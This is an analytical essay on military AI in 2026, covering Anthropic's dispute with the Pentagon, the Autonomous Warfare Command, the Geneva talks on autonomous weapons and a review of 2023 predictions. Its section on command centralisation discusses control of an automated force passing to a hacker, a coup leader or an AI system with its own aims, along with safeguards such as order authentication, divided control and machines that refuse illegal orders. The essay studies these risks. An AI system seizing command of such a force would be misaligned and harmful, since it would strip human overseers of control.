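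The first was between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. On 26 February 2026, two days before the attack on Iran, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". EurAsian Times, which quotes the statement, also says Claude played a central role in the war that followed.

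The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, but a federal appeals court upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

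The winning argument in the appeals court was about a supplier's hold over military software, not about China or Russia. Rivalry was still part of the context, since Hegseth had already said that moving too slowly was more dangerous than imperfect alignment. The case doesn't establish that the Pentagon planned to use Claude in a weapon without human supervision, since a government may refuse a restriction because it objects to a company setting the terms. But a company's ability to refuse would have been one check on automation, and the ruling weakens it. Amodei objected that the systems were unreliable, so his objection would apply less as they improved.

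The second was the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced around the end of September to oversee the military's use of drones and AI. An internal memo of 30 November set a target of beginning operations by 1 October 2027 (DefenseScoop, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The command's purpose is administrative, to bring scattered drone programmes together. A single headquarters could improve testing and make it clearer who is responsible for a mistake. It would also give a group of senior officers budgets and careers that depend on autonomous weapons, which would be a source of pressure even without a foreign rival.

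The third was a decision in Geneva on 21 November 2026, when states that belong to a UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted treaty negotiations to begin in 2026, and seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting them. The convention works by consensus, so any member could block the talks.

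Most governments favoured going further to restrain autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports a committee vote of 156 to 5 in November 2025, with 8 abstentions, and the campaign's later *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports a higher total for 2026. The 2025 resolution warned of "an emerging arms race", officially treating rivalry as a reason for restraint rather than for handing over more decisions.

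Activists blamed mainly Russia and the United States for the weak result in Geneva. According to ABC News, the two countries resisted because they wanted more freedom to develop autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. States in an arms race would behave roughly this way, but so would a powerful state that expects to benefit from a new weapon and sees no need to limit itself.

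Official reasons are imperfect evidence, because a government may be reluctant to admit that it fears a rival, or may exaggerate the fear to get money from its parliament. Even so, the range of reasons in 2026 suggests that competition was one pressure among several. The others included jamming, the wish to strike more targets, a dispute over who controls a supplier's software, and bureaucratic ambition.

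### Control that collects at the top

Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, written for the research organisation Forethought, describes a danger that remains when one human is in charge of everything. The promises about nuclear weapons are all meant to prevent a different danger, that of having no human in charge.

Armies depend on officers to pass orders down and break them into smaller tasks. "Take this island" becomes instructions to steer a ship, prepare a landing craft and fire at a particular gun. The people who receive these orders nearly always obey, but they can question an order that makes no sense in their situation, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is plainly illegal. This limits the damage that a mad general, a forged order or a hacker can do.

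Machines that follow every authentic order remove that limit. Torges sees an early form of this in the American plan for one crewed fighter to direct several autonomous aircraft, which would replace pilots who could have hesitated. Next, an autonomous lead drone could receive an order such as "suppress the air defences" and direct a whole swarm. In principle, armies could keep automating higher levels of command until one person directs the entire force.

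Replacing officers with obedient machines would remove the chance that someone refuses an illegal order. Suppose such an order needs the cooperation of ten officers, and each has a 10 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all ten obey is about 35 percent, compared with 100 percent for the machines. Real officers influence one another, so this protection is probably smaller than in the example, and in some armies it may hardly exist.

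Whoever controls the top of such a force controls all of it. That might be a foreign hacker, a leader who wants to stage a coup, or an AI system with its own aims. Only the last is a loss of human control in the usual sense. A coup would take control away from everyone else and give one person more of it than any commander in history. The US–Chinese promise would not help against a coup, because a human would still be making the decision.

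Torges borrows his remedies from the handling of nuclear weapons, which have always put enormous force under the control of a few people. Armies can use codes so that only genuine orders work, and divide a force so that one compromised headquarters controls only part of it. They can also require a second person to agree to an order, or build machines that refuse plainly illegal orders. He expects armies to adopt the codes and the divided control willingly, since these protect the commander, but to resist checks on the commander's own orders.

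This seems right, so the third kind of safeguard is the one parliaments and courts would have to insist on. But a machine that can refuse orders has its own dangers. Its designers would have to define illegality precisely enough for software to apply the definition in combat, and an enemy might learn how to trigger a refusal.

Torges also uses the racing argument. He thinks armies will automate mainly to gain capability at lower cost, but that once an adversary has done so, matching it may become "a forced move". The fully automated force he describes is still hypothetical. In 2026 armies were automating parts of intelligence work, targeting and flying, and there were still many people between the top commander and the weapon.

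### How the 2023 predictions have fared

The predictions in the table come from the Overview. The evidence runs to the beginning of December 2026.

| Prediction from 2023 | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Armies will let machines choose whom to attack | Some drones that can strike independently have seen combat | Activists who want a ban say that wide use has not happened |
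| Armies will phase out the human in the loop | Personnel reportedly approved Lavender's targets in about 20 seconds; the US hit 1,000 targets in a day in Iran | People still formally approve most strikes, and officials cancelled the boarding of the Chinese ship |
| Competition with rivals will drive the change | Hegseth put speed ahead of imperfect alignment; Klare links American votes at the UN to talk of a race | The checks looked weakest against enemies with no comparable AI; jamming and the wish for more targets explain much of the rest |
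| Leaders will give machines control over retaliation | No nuclear state has formally renounced it; AI is entering the analysis that informs a launch decision | Four nuclear states have affirmed human control; Scharre and Depp found nuclear uses a low priority at the Pentagon |
| A machine's error could start a war before anyone can stop it | A chatbot's mistake put American aircraft in the air against a Chinese ship | People found the error in time, and no automated systems were exchanging fire |
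| States will not hold back unless they trust others to do the same | Every nuclear-armed state opposed or abstained on the 2025 resolution; the Geneva decision contains no binding rules | The US and China made a joint statement despite their rivalry, and talks on autonomous weapons continue until 2028 |
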